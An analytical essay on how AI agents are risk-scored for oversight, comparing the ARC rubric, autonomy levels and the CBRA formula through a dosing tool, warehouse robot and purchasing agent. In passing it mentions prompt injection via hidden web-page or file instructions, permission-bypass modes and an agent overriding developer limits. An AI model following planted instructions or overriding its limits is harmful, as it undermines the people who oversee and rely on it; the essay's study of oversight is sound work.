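# Uniform and tailored risk assessment for different kinds of AI agents

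## Three kinds of agent and the basics of risk scoring

Risk scoring of AI agents means rating each agent on a fixed set of properties to decide how closely people should oversee it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps on its own, such as calling a software tool, moving a machine or making a payment. Some frameworks also count tools that only advise. Companies score the agents they build or buy, and financial regulators have begun to require something similar. An agent with a low score might get activity logs and a yearly review, while one with a high score might need outside testing and a decision by the board. Whether one scoring sheet can work for very different agents is an open question, and the difficulty is easiest to see in how each agent causes harm.

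A decision-support tool offers information or recommendations while a person makes the final decision. In a hospital, such a tool might read a patient's record and suggest a drug and a dose. If it misses a kidney condition and suggests twice the safe amount, the patient is harmed only if a doctor accepts the figure and a nurse gives the drug. Either may catch the mistake, depending on how rushed they are and how often the tool has been right before. A good record can make things worse, because people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is correct most of the time, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

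A physical agent is an AI system that controls a machine, such as a warehouse robot that carries shelves along aisles where people also walk. If the software classifies a crouching worker as a box, the robot could drive into the worker and injure them perhaps a second later, with no one reviewing the decision first. The limits on the damage are mostly mechanical: the robot's weight and speed, its brakes, and a bumper that cuts the power whatever the software has computed.

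The last system, a purchasing agent with a company card, is a transaction agent, one that can buy, pay, trade or approve claims on someone's behalf. Its errors cause harm when a payment goes through. It might order 500 chairs instead of 50, or send money to a fraudster whose web page contained hidden instructions for the agent. A single loss is often small and sometimes recoverable, since a supplier may take the chairs back. But the agent can place hundreds of orders overnight, and Mitchell and colleagues mention the extreme case of an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to.

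Much of the literature mainly distinguishes between advising and acting. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, observe that chatbots often cause harm when users act on their outputs, while agents can cause it directly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of permission, with failures becoming actions instead of advice at the third. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls the risk of a system that only informs people "minimal" because it cannot act. That seems right for a chatbot that answers questions about office policy, but wrong for the dosing tool, where the doctor acts on the advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and scales, lists over-reliance as a danger even at the first level of autonomy.

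### Risk before and after safeguards

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it in nearly the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

Neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them is the obvious choice, and it works well enough for the purchasing agent. If one order in 100 is wrong and the average wrong order costs $200, the expected loss is $2 an order. The same calculation for the robot needs a figure for a crushed foot, and for the dosing tool it needs a figure for a poisoned patient. Somebody has to choose those figures before the three systems can share a scale. NIST warns that risk measurements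 can be oversimplified or gamed, and can fail to account for differences between affected groups and contexts.

Assessors also need to know whether they are measuring risk before or after controls. NIST's *Inherent Risk* glossary entry defines inherent risk as the risk to an organisation before management acts to alter its severity. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines residual risk as the portion that remains after controls. Reavis gives the example of an agent that may approve expenses up to $1,000 and must pass anything larger to a person. The purchasing agent's inherent risk, without such a limit, extends to whatever the card allows. The limit would prevent any single unreviewed order from losing more than $1,000, but 300 wrong orders of $900 each would still lose $270,000.

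The distinction is harder to draw for the dosing tool. If the doctor's check counts as a safeguard, the inherent risk is that of a machine prescribing drugs unsupervised, which is much higher than if the check counts as part of the tool. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) helps somewhat by separating approval from reversibility. Developers decide whether a person must approve an action when they design the interaction, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and how hard it is to reverse in practice. For example, a manager's approval does not make a bank transfer easier to recover.

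### From rubric to tier

A rubric is a list of properties, called dimensions, with written descriptions, called anchors, of what earns each score. The example below is invented and much smaller than the rubrics organisations use.

| Dimension | Anchor for 1 | Anchor for 2 | Anchor for 3 | Dosing tool | Warehouse robot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can step in while the agent acts | Nobody watches in real time | 1 | 2 | 2 |
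| Power to act | Gives information only | Changes records or documents | Moves objects or money | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Errors can be undone | Errors can be undone in part | Errors cannot be undone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines separate scores into one result, here a plain average. That result places the agent in a tier, which determines the controls it must have. If an average below 1.5 is low, 1.5 up to 2.5 is medium, and 2.5 or above is high, then the robot is in the high tier, the purchasing agent in the medium and the dosing tool in the low.

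Assessors could dispute the dosing tool's 1 for reversibility. One who is scoring the suggestion will give a 1, because a doctor can ignore it or the tool can withdraw it, but one who is scoring the dose will give a 3. The 3 raises the average to 1.67 and moves the tool up a tier, even though both assessors followed the anchors faithfully. Such disagreement lowers a rubric's reliability, which is the degree to which different assessors give the same system the same score. Reliability is separate from validity, the degree to which the score reflects the real risk.

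More specific anchors leave less room for dispute, but they also tie a rubric to the kinds of system it was written for. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10, with three reference points. Retrieving information with no further action scores 1, making recommendations to a human decision-maker with consequential authority scores 5, and having direct write access to a trading system or credit-decision engine, with no human confirmation, scores 10. An assessor could place the dosing tool at 5 fairly easily, which is far from Reavis's "minimal". The robot has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale measures financial or operational harm and none of its reference points involves an injury. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is intended to be broader and applies twelve dimensions to seven types of agent.

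### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy appears in nearly every rubric, and several take their scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

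At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and carries out the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent work from a shared plan and split the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's work. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and can pause the work but may be unable to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

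The purchasing agent could operate at any of these levels. A clerk might do the ordering while the agent compares prices, or the agent might restock the whole office unattended. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, such as the hospital's, and level 4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. They also think oversight at level 4 can weaken, because users who approve many requests may stop reading them. An agent that needs only a simple approval to finish a risky task is about as risky as one that needs none.

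Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but can run all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A rubric that scores only autonomy would rate the calculator agent as riskier.

Staufer and colleagues applied the levels to 30 general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agent often operated at 3 to 5. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, and noted that a chat agent's uses can range from answering questions (level 1) to acting on websites unaided (level 4), all through the same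 interface. The level therefore describes a particular configuration, and an assessor who gives each product a single level will often be wrong about some of its uses.

Measuring the level is also harder than assigning it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no help, then increasing user involvement until it passes a set threshold. The help it needed determines its level. This method fits poorly with their own definition. A clumsy agent that developers built to run alone would fail without help and receive a low level, even though nobody would supervise it in use.

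### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that risks to people increase as users cede more control. Like Feng's scale, theirs has five levels, but it tracks how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and with which step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

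Mitchell and colleagues consider how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some risks, such as false statements, are present at every level because they come from the underlying language model. Autonomy amplifies many of these risks. An inaccuracy that a reader could have corrected can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent one error can cause the next. For other values, such as efficiency, benefits and risks grow together. At the top level, they argue, an agent that creates its own code could override the limits its developers set, and they find no clear benefit to justify that risk. They therefore favour semi-autonomous systems, with people keeping some control.

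This is a reasoned review based on research literature, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and it contains no accident rates by level. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. The episode supports human checks in general, but a missile warning system is very different from a purchasing agent.

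For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, for risk and for autonomy on separate scales from 1 to 10. It averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 and 2.9. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy.

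These groups come from a list of extremes, so they show that risk and autonomy do not always rise together, but not how often they diverge. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it saw each action in isolation. Its risk scale runs from no consequences to substantial harm if something goes wrong, which is closer to severity than to risk in the full sense.

Even so, the ratings don't really contradict Mitchell and colleagues. Their claim is most plausible about one system before and after its users give it more freedom, whereas Anthropic compared different tasks. Any given robot may become more dangerous with less supervision, yet a closely supervised robot may still be more dangerous than an unsupervised agent that orders stationery. Autonomy would then be a fair guide to the relative risk of two purchasing agents, but a poor one for comparing a purchasing agent with a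 robot. Reavis reaches a similar view from practice, noting that the same level of autonomy carries very different risk over easily reversible actions than over financial transactions.

### Comparison across kinds, accuracy within them

A uniform framework applies the same dimensions, anchors and aggregation rule to every kind of agent. Its appeal is that "high" would mean the same level of risk for the robot as for the purchasing agent, and one list could rank both. A tailored framework uses dimensions, anchors or thresholds specific to one kind of agent. Such frameworks can score the robot on its stopping distance, the purchasing agent on its spending limit, and the dosing tool on how often doctors catch its mistakes. Tailoring is meant to make scores more accurate within each kind, but scores for different kinds no longer share a scale.

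A company with hundreds of agents has the strongest reason to want uniformity, because it must decide where to send a limited number of reviewers. Its regulator has a similar reason, because it compares many companies. For example, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed that firms keep a register of their AI systems and assess inherent and residual risk consistently across all of them, based on impact, complexity and reliance. The regulator issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, with requirements taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028.

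Even with a single method, people can disagree about which factors should go into it. In its reply to the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a financial industry association, asked for flexibility and cautioned against making complexity a primary driver of the rating. It argued that risk comes from how firms use AI, how much they rely on it and what it can affect.

A general rating of "high" is little help to the engineer who has to make the warehouse robot safer, because it doesn't show whether the brakes or the sensors need work. Criteria specific to robots might. A buyer may need both tailored and uniform assessments. A hospital choosing among three dosing tools needs to compare them accurately with each other, while its finance department, deciding what to insure, may want to compare the chosen tool with everything else the hospital runs. Neither kind of assessment makes up for missing information,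 and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in. A vendor's own score may also not apply to the buyer's use of the system because, as NIST notes, those who deploy a system may not recognise that their use brings risks its developer did not foresee.

Reavis sees value in a common vocabulary but leaves open whether one scale of autonomy should be universal or vary by industry. For scoring as a whole, the choice between a uniform and a tailored approach depends on two separate questions. The first is whether the robot and the purchasing agent expose people to about the same level of risk if they land in the same tier. The second is whether, if two warehouse robots get different scores, the one with the higher score is more dangerous. A layered framework, with a common core for all agents and added criteria for particular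 kinds, would have to do well on both.

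## How one rubric scores every kind of agent

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification framework, or ARC, comes close to a purely uniform framework. Its seven types of agent include tools that give advice, machines that move and software that makes payments. Liu, Saxena and Asthana published it in July 2026 for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit. It is different from the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, which has the same initials and which Khoo, Foo and Lee present in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025). The TrustX paper gives example scores for all seven types, so a reader can redo the arithmetic and compare the scores with the framework's own descriptions.

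### Twelve dimensions on a scale of three

An assessor first uses a checklist of six properties, such as adaptation and iteration, to judge how agentic the system is. The assessor then picks one of five autonomy levels and scores the system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* groups the dimensions into four categories and explains them with short questions, which the table below paraphrases. The last column lists the features that Liu and colleagues mention when one of their example types scores a 3.

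| Category | Dimension | Question | What earned a 3 in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decision power | Autonomy | How independently does the system act? | Running with no more than a human monitor |
| | Decision scope | How broadly does it decide? | No type scored 3 |
| | Temporal coupling | Do risks compound over time? | Acting continuously in feedback loops |
| Action authority and reach | Action authority | What actions can it take? | Acting in safety-critical surroundings |
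| | System reach | Which systems can it access? | Calling other companies' services |
| | Blast radius | How far could the effects spread? | Working among the public |
| Persistence and control | Persistence | Does it retain information? | Monitoring live systems without a break |
| | Reversibility | Can its actions be undone? | Actions that may be impossible to undo |
| | Control | Does it direct other agents? | No type scored 3 |
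| Data authority and confidentiality | Data sensitivity | What sensitive data can it access? | Regulated data, such as medical or financial records |
| | Data aggregation | What can it infer from the data? | No type scored 3 |
| | Data egress | What can it send out? | Several outside routes by which data could leak |

Each score has an anchor. For action authority, a 1 is "Read-only or advisory" and a 3 is "Full transaction execution authority". In the examples, memory that lasts for one session gets a 2 for persistence, and access to a company's internal documents or confidential source code gets a 2 for data sensitivity.

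These descriptions concern what a system can do and touch, whatever its vendor calls it. Anchors written this way suit many kinds of agent, because "can it send data outside the company?" has an answer for both a chatbot and a forklift. An anchor works less well when its wording is specific to one kind of agent. The top anchor for action authority is about executing transactions, so someone scoring a warehouse robot has to decide by analogy whether driving a shelf down an aisle is equivalent. Liu and colleagues evidently think it is, since they give physical agents a 3, but they give transaction agents a 1.

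### How the scores become a tier

ARC has three tiers. Typical controls for the low tier are documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. For the medium tier, they include limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. The high tier adds external validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the agent before deployment.

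An average score of 1.5 separates the low and medium tiers. Liu and colleagues add a "critical dimension" approach, under which a single 3 puts an agent in the high tier whatever its other scores. They treat a 2 in much the same way. Their knowledge assistant, a chatbot that retrieves and summarises information, averages only 1.17, but they place it in the medium tier because two of its scores are 2.

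Under these rules, the average never changes an agent's tier. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension averages 1 and is low. Scores are whole numbers, so an average of 1.5 requires at least one 2 or 3, which already puts the agent above the low tier. An agent with no 3s cannot average more than 2, so the average can't move it into the high tier either. An assessor could skip the average and use the highest of the twelve scores, where 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high.

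| Type of agent | Total out of 36 | Average | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | System reach, data egress | High |
| Physical agent | 23 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | High |
| Decision support | 17 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
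| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | None | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | None | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 14 | 1.17 | None | Medium |

The totals still suggest an odd ranking. A tool-using agent, which might only look things up through other companies' software, scores two points higher than a category that includes surgical robots and self-driving cars. A company that used the totals to decide which of its high-tier agents to review first would start with the tool-using agent.

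Four of the seven types would be low risk if only the average score counted, but none is under the actual rules, because a low rating requires a 1 on all twelve dimensions and every type in the table scores at least 2 for data sensitivity. The standard is demanding, since an agent that remembers only the current session already scores a 2 for that. The chatbot that answers questions about office policy would probably fail on two dimensions, because it reads internal documents and remembers the previous question. It would then be subject to the medium tier's controls, including a kill switch. Some real systems must qualify as low, perhaps a tool that answers one question at a time from public web pages, but for the common types ARC has only two tiers in practice.

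### Why advice and machines both come out high

Liu and colleagues give decision-support tools a 3 for data sensitivity, a 2 each for decision scope, blast radius and data aggregation, and a 1 for each of the other eight dimensions. Data sensitivity gets a 3 because some of these tools, such as clinical and financial ones, handle regulated data. The total of 17 puts the tools in the high tier, but a 2 for data sensitivity would lower it to 16, which is in the medium tier.

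ARC would rate the hospital's dosing tool high because it reads patients' records. That is probably the right tier, but the rating reflects the risk to privacy and misses the risk of an overdose. Suppose the hospital buys a version that never sees a record. The doctor types in an age, a weight and a measure of kidney function, and the tool returns a dose. Its data sensitivity score would fall to 2 or lower, and the tool would drop to medium unless the assessor raised another score, though an overdose would harm the patient just as badly. A program that only drafts appointment letters from patients' records would be rated high.

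An assessor could account for the overdose by scoring the reversibility of the dose instead of the suggestion, and a score of 3 would keep the second version in the high tier. But Liu and colleagues give decision support a 1 for reversibility, so assessors who follow that example will not count the harm to the patient.

Physical agents' place in the high tier depends less on any single score. They score 3 for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility, 2 for temporal coupling, persistence and data sensitivity, and 1 for the remaining five. Any one of the four 3s would be enough to put them in the high tier. Two assessors could disagree about whether a warehouse robot that works behind a fence should score 3 for blast radius, and the tier would stay the same. The drawback is that safety improvements can also leave the tier unchanged. If an engineer replaced the robot with one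 too light and slow to injure anyone seriously, and the assessor lowered the blast radius and reversibility scores to match, the robot would stay in the high tier because of its autonomy and action authority.

Autonomy alone can also put a harmless agent in the high tier. In the examples, types at the fifth level of autonomy score 3 on that dimension, types at the third level score 2, and types at the first or second level score 1. On that pattern, the agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator would go into the high tier with the surgical robot.

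The rows of the table are also less comparable than they look. Liu and colleagues say that the scores are illustrative and reflect typical deployments, but for physical agents they take the autonomy level from what they call the riskiest case, and for coding assistants they choose the mildest product on the market, which only completes lines of code. Decision support gets its decisive 3 from a feature that only some of these tools have. Different choices would move some types to other tiers. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a knowledge assistant would be high if it remembered users between sessions and worked with regulated data. Their advice to run ARC on specific systems and not infer a tier from the type is good, and it applies to their own table.

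### Rescoring the transaction agent

The transaction agent scores 2 for autonomy, persistence and data sensitivity and 1 for everything else, including action authority. Liu and colleagues describe these agents as executing purchases, payments and claims. They put them at the third level of autonomy, where an agent relies on a person's preferences but still carries out actions by itself. A 1 for action authority means "Read-only or advisory", which doesn't fit an agent that executes payments.

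If the agent can complete payments unaided, it fits the anchor for 3, "Full transaction execution authority". Changing that score raises the total from 15 to 17 and the average from 1.25 to 1.42, the same figures as for decision support. The agent now also has one 3 and belongs in the high tier, as decision support does. It would need outside validation and perhaps the board's approval, whereas under the published score it needs a kill switch and closer monitoring.

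Other scores in the row look low as well. Tool-using agents get a 3 for system reach and a 3 for data egress because they call other companies' services, through which data can leak. The purchasing agent with the company card does this whenever it orders from a supplier's website or sends a payment through a bank. Raising those two scores to 3 as well brings its total to 21. Physical agents get a 3 for reversibility because their actions cannot always be undone, and the same is true of a transfer to a fraudster. Giving the purchasing agent a 3 there too brings its total to 23, the same as the physical agent's.

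The transaction agent's score of 2 for persistence is a smaller puzzle. Liu and colleagues note that this agent can draw on a history of transactions and accounts that carries over between sessions. For the knowledge assistant that remembers users between sessions, they list persistence among the reasons for moving it to the high tier.

A medium tier may well be correct for some purchasing agents. An agent that fills a shopping basket and leaves the payment to a clerk might deserve the 1, though it would then mostly give advice. An agent with a firm limit, such as $1,000 an order, arguably has less than full authority, so a 2 would be reasonable. The total would then be 16, a medium tier, provided the assessor did not give a 3 to anything else. The printed score of 1 is still hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of what purchasing agents do.

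*Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, by ARC co-author Saxena, helps explain the mismatch. Drawing on conversations with banks and payment networks, Saxena describes transaction agents that at first flagged anomalies and waited for a person to act. The banks then relaxed the confirmation steps because the system was reliable, raised the limits on its autonomy and connected it to more software. Each change was reasonable, but the resulting agent had the powers of a high-risk system and the controls of a cautious pilot from eighteen months earlier. On Saxena's account, the agent's score for action authority should have risen from 1 in the pilot to 3 after these changes.

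Liu and colleagues say that medium is arguably the lowest tier for any transaction agent that deals with customers, and that extra functions would easily push it higher, which they think is common in large companies. They cite consumer protection rules and two pieces of American guidance on how banks should manage the risk of their models, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and it supports the argument less than the citation suggests. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the version from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. A bank may choose to apply the same principles to a purchasing agent, but SR 26-2 does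 not set a minimum tier for one. Consumer protection law may still do so in effect.

### Dimensions that hardly apply

Some of the twelve questions make little sense for some agents. A chatbot that only retrieves documents takes no actions, so there is nothing to reverse, and a robot that works alone directs no other agents. Every cell in the example table still has a score. An agent gets a 1 where a dimension hardly applies, the same score as an agent that is safe on a dimension that fully applies. The knowledge assistant gets its 1 for reversibility because the dimension hardly applies. Liu and colleagues explain the assistant's low scores by saying that such tools reach few outside systems, rarely make decisions and do not necessarily take actions.

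This lowers the average of any agent whose risks are concentrated in a few dimensions. The physical agent scores 1 on control, data aggregation and data egress. If an assessor left those three out as not applicable, the other nine scores would average 2.22, compared with 1.92 for all twelve. In a framework that set tiers by average score, every dimension that didn't apply to an agent would pull its average down, and a rubric with three dimensions about data would lower a robot's average considerably. ARC avoids this because it sets the tier by the highest score, and a 1 can be the highest only if all twelve scores are 1.

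But the rule cannot help where the rubric omits a factor that matters. For a dosing tool, one such factor might be how often doctors catch its mistakes, which none of the twelve dimensions measures directly. An assessor who knows that the doctors on a ward accept nearly every suggestion could perhaps give the tool a higher autonomy score, reasoning that the doctor's decision has become a formality. Another assessor using the same rubric would give it a 1 because a human makes the final decision.

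### Extra questions for coding assistants

Liu and colleagues depart from the common sheet only for coding assistants, which write and edit software, because these tools have an unusually wide range of capabilities that the user largely determines. The same product might complete a line of code for one programmer and run for half an hour on live systems for another. The paper bases its list of coding risks on disclosed incidents, and its references include reports of attackers planting instructions in the files that such assistants read.

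The extension has three parts. A list of 20 capabilities, such as code completion, debugging and security scanning, replaces the six-property checklist. Four deployment models then describe how the company uses the assistant:

| Deployment model | What the assistant can do | Tier the paper expects |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggests code, but runs and changes nothing | Low |
| File-level agent | Changes files with approval | Medium |
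| Autonomous multi-step agent | Works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals | Medium to high |
| Production-connected agent | Reaches live, cloud or regulated systems | High |

Finally, a list of 20 risk factors replaces the general ones that accompany the core rubric. Five concern the integrity of the code and its components. For example, an assistant might recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could then register that name. Ten concern manipulation of the assistant, such as through instructions hidden in invisible characters. The last five concern access, including leaked passwords and modes that bypass permission requests.

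Liu and colleagues state that neither the capabilities nor the deployment model enters the final tier calculation. They help the user choose a level of autonomy and score the same twelve dimensions that apply to every agent. The worked example also leaves out the risk factors because they are too specific to each use, so the autocomplete tool's tier comes entirely from the core rubric. A user would expect the low tier for autocomplete from the deployment table, but the scoring produces medium, with a 2 for persistence and a 2 for data sensitivity because the tool keeps track of an open and possibly confidential codebase.

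The extension is best understood as a set of tailored prompts for a uniform score. The prompts have some value, because a programmer who has just ticked "permission bypass" and "production system access" is less likely to put 1 for action authority. A similar list of payment powers for the transaction agent, running from "prepares an order for approval" to "pays without limit", might have prevented its published score of 1. Robots have no extension either, although Liu and colleagues describe their risks as unique. The reasons given for the coding assistant extension don't obviously exclude transaction agents or robots. What a purchasing agent can do, for example, also varies greatly with how its owner sets it up.

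The institute's other tailoring is mostly by industry. Saxena describes ARC as "sector-neutral" by design, with a finance extension to link its results to the rules for banking, payments and lending. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched that extension in June 2026, following a similar programme for health care in Britain. The institute's *TrustX for Finance* keeps the twelve dimensions and offers working-group members "finance-calibrated classifications" and "scoring refinements". According to the institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance*, each industry track has its own risk classification, controls and criteria, and tracks for insurance, energy and industrial operations are to come.

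A single industry can use several kinds of agent. A health-care track would group a hospital's dosing tools, the robots that carry its linen and the software that orders its gloves. A finance track would come closer to matching one kind, because it would mainly cover payment agents, and its bankers may well correct the score for action authority. But if they correct it only within their own track, identical purchasing agents at a bank and a hospital could end up in different tiers.

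### The case for strictness

Liu and colleagues expect some critics to call ARC too restrictive, since a single score of 3 is enough for the highest tier. They concede that this could discourage risky products that also have large benefits, such as software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Britain's National Health Service introduced this software despite its high-risk features, and Liu and colleagues say it has greatly improved efficiency.

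Their main reply is that no number of low scores should cancel out a high one. This is persuasive as an argument against averaging. A surgical robot does not become safer because it sends no data to other companies, but averaging would lower its risk score for that reason. They also argue that early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products which ignore governance will not survive once the rules become binding. The last point is a rather insecure prediction about law, since the exclusion of agentic AI from the American bank guidance shows that binding rules can be slow to arrive even in a heavily regulated industry.

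The reply doesn't settle whether a 3 means the same thing on every dimension. Letting one high score decide the tier makes sense only if access to regulated data needs about as much oversight as irreversible actions that could injure the public. Liu and colleagues don't argue that it does, and the controls are nearly the same for both. Yet an outside validator of the appointment-letter program would check access rights and data leaks, while the validator of a surgical robot would need to test the machine. ARC puts both in the same tier, so whoever writes the report to the board has to explain the difference.

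Strictness is also a bigger drawback when many agents score high. A company applying ARC as the examples suggest would put its autonomous agents, tool-using agents, robots and many of its decision-support tools in the top tier, along with its purchasing agents if it scored them by the anchors. A top tier that large is little help to a company with hundreds of agents and too few reviewers. Other formulas, such as products and weighted sums, spread agents out more, but they again let low scores offset high ones.

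### No test of the scores so far

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, which they have tried to reduce with detailed guidance. An assessment describes an agent at one point in time and can miss later changes, so they recommend repeating it after any significant change, such as a new integration or wider access to data. They expect the framework to become outdated quickly, and say that it currently works best for financial services and health care. It does not yet cover systems made up of several agents.

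The first of these limits matters more under ARC's rule than it would under an average, because one score can decide the tier. Suppose an agent should score 2 on all twelve dimensions, which makes it medium, and an assessor has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly giving a 3 on each. About 46% of assessments (1 − 0.95¹²) would then contain at least one mistake and put the agent in the wrong tier. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a nervous assessor marks everything up, and clustering would lower this figure. Mistakes are much less likely to lower the physical agent's tier, because an assessor would have to underrate four dimensions at once. The tiers for decision support and the rescored transaction agent each depend on one score.

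This is not especially hard to test. For *Classifying AI Systems*, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had more than 360 people make over 1,800 classifications using four frameworks, and compared how consistent and accurate the results were. No comparable study of ARC seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor has any study of whether agents in its high tier go on to cause more harm than those in its medium tier. The institute's public registry, with its published scoring logic and worked entries, would be a convenient starting point for the first kind of study. Several assessors could score the same agents without seeing the official answers.

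In November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) opened the TrustX Assurance Lab, which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for them. Its results could show that the purchasing agent respects its $1,000 limit, but not whether the agent belongs in the medium or the high tier.

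## How the choice of formula changes the ranking

ARC in effect sets an agent's tier by its highest score. Other published instruments multiply their ratings, add an uplift to a security score or take a weighted sum. The formula can matter as much as the ratings. Two assessors who agree on every rating for the dosing tool and the purchasing agent can still disagree about which is riskier if one multiplies the ratings and the other adds them.

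### Multiplying four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) offers companies a short formula for deciding how many security controls an AI system needs:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without a person's approval, and permission is what it can read, change or run in the company's software. Impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), which previews the method, says the method will let companies compare unlike systems "on a level field".

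The published version mentions a five-point scale in its prose, but the scale it prints has three points, low (1), medium (2) and high (3). It describes three tiers through examples, without giving the scores that separate them. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a web page on security measurement, gives ratings from 1 to 4 and puts the low tier at 1 to 6, medium at 7 to 24 and high at 25 or more, but the original includes neither this scale nor these cutoffs. The original also contains an arithmetic error. An agent that can change access rights in live systems gets ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a printed total of 48, but the product is 54. No four ratings on a three-point scale multiply to 48, but four ratings on a four-point scale can (4 × 3 × 2 × 2), so the number may come from an earlier draft.

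The ratings below are invented and use the printed three-point scale.

| Agent | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Purchasing agent with a spending limit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Dosing tool | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Warehouse robot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

The purchasing agent gets a 3 for criticality because CBRA advises a higher score for systems that control payments. The dosing tool gets a 1 for autonomy because it can only make recommendations, under clear human review, which fits the lowest description. The purchasing agent therefore scores three times as high as the dosing tool. ARC's published examples reverse this order, placing decision support in the high tier and transaction agents in the medium tier.

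A four-point scale gives the same order. If the dosing tool's criticality rises to 4 and the other invented ratings don't change, the tool scores 4 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 24 and the purchasing agent still scores 54. Under the unofficial thresholds, the tool is medium by one point and the purchasing agent is high.

The dosing tool's total is low mainly because it scores 1 for autonomy. On the printed scale, no tool with that autonomy score can total more than 27 (3 × 1 × 3 × 3), a third of the maximum of 81, however many patients it could harm. Using the formula therefore means assuming that a doctor's review cuts the risk to a third of what it would be if the tool acted alone. That estimate is too high if doctors catch 19 bad doses in 20, and much too low if they accept nearly everything. Permission has a similar effect. The version of the tool that never sees a patient's record would score 1 for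 permission, which would halve the total to 9, although an overdose would be just as harmful.

CBRA's written examples don't match this ranking. The Cloud Security Alliance rates a system that recommends medication doses as high risk, because patients could suffer if clinicians trust it blindly. It also rates assembly-line robots as high risk, because an error could injure workers. It rates a retail agent that negotiates with suppliers and orders stock as medium risk, because managers can step in to correct it. A company that followed these examples would review the dosing tool and the robot first, while one that followed the multiplied scores above would start with the purchasing agent and leave the robot until last.

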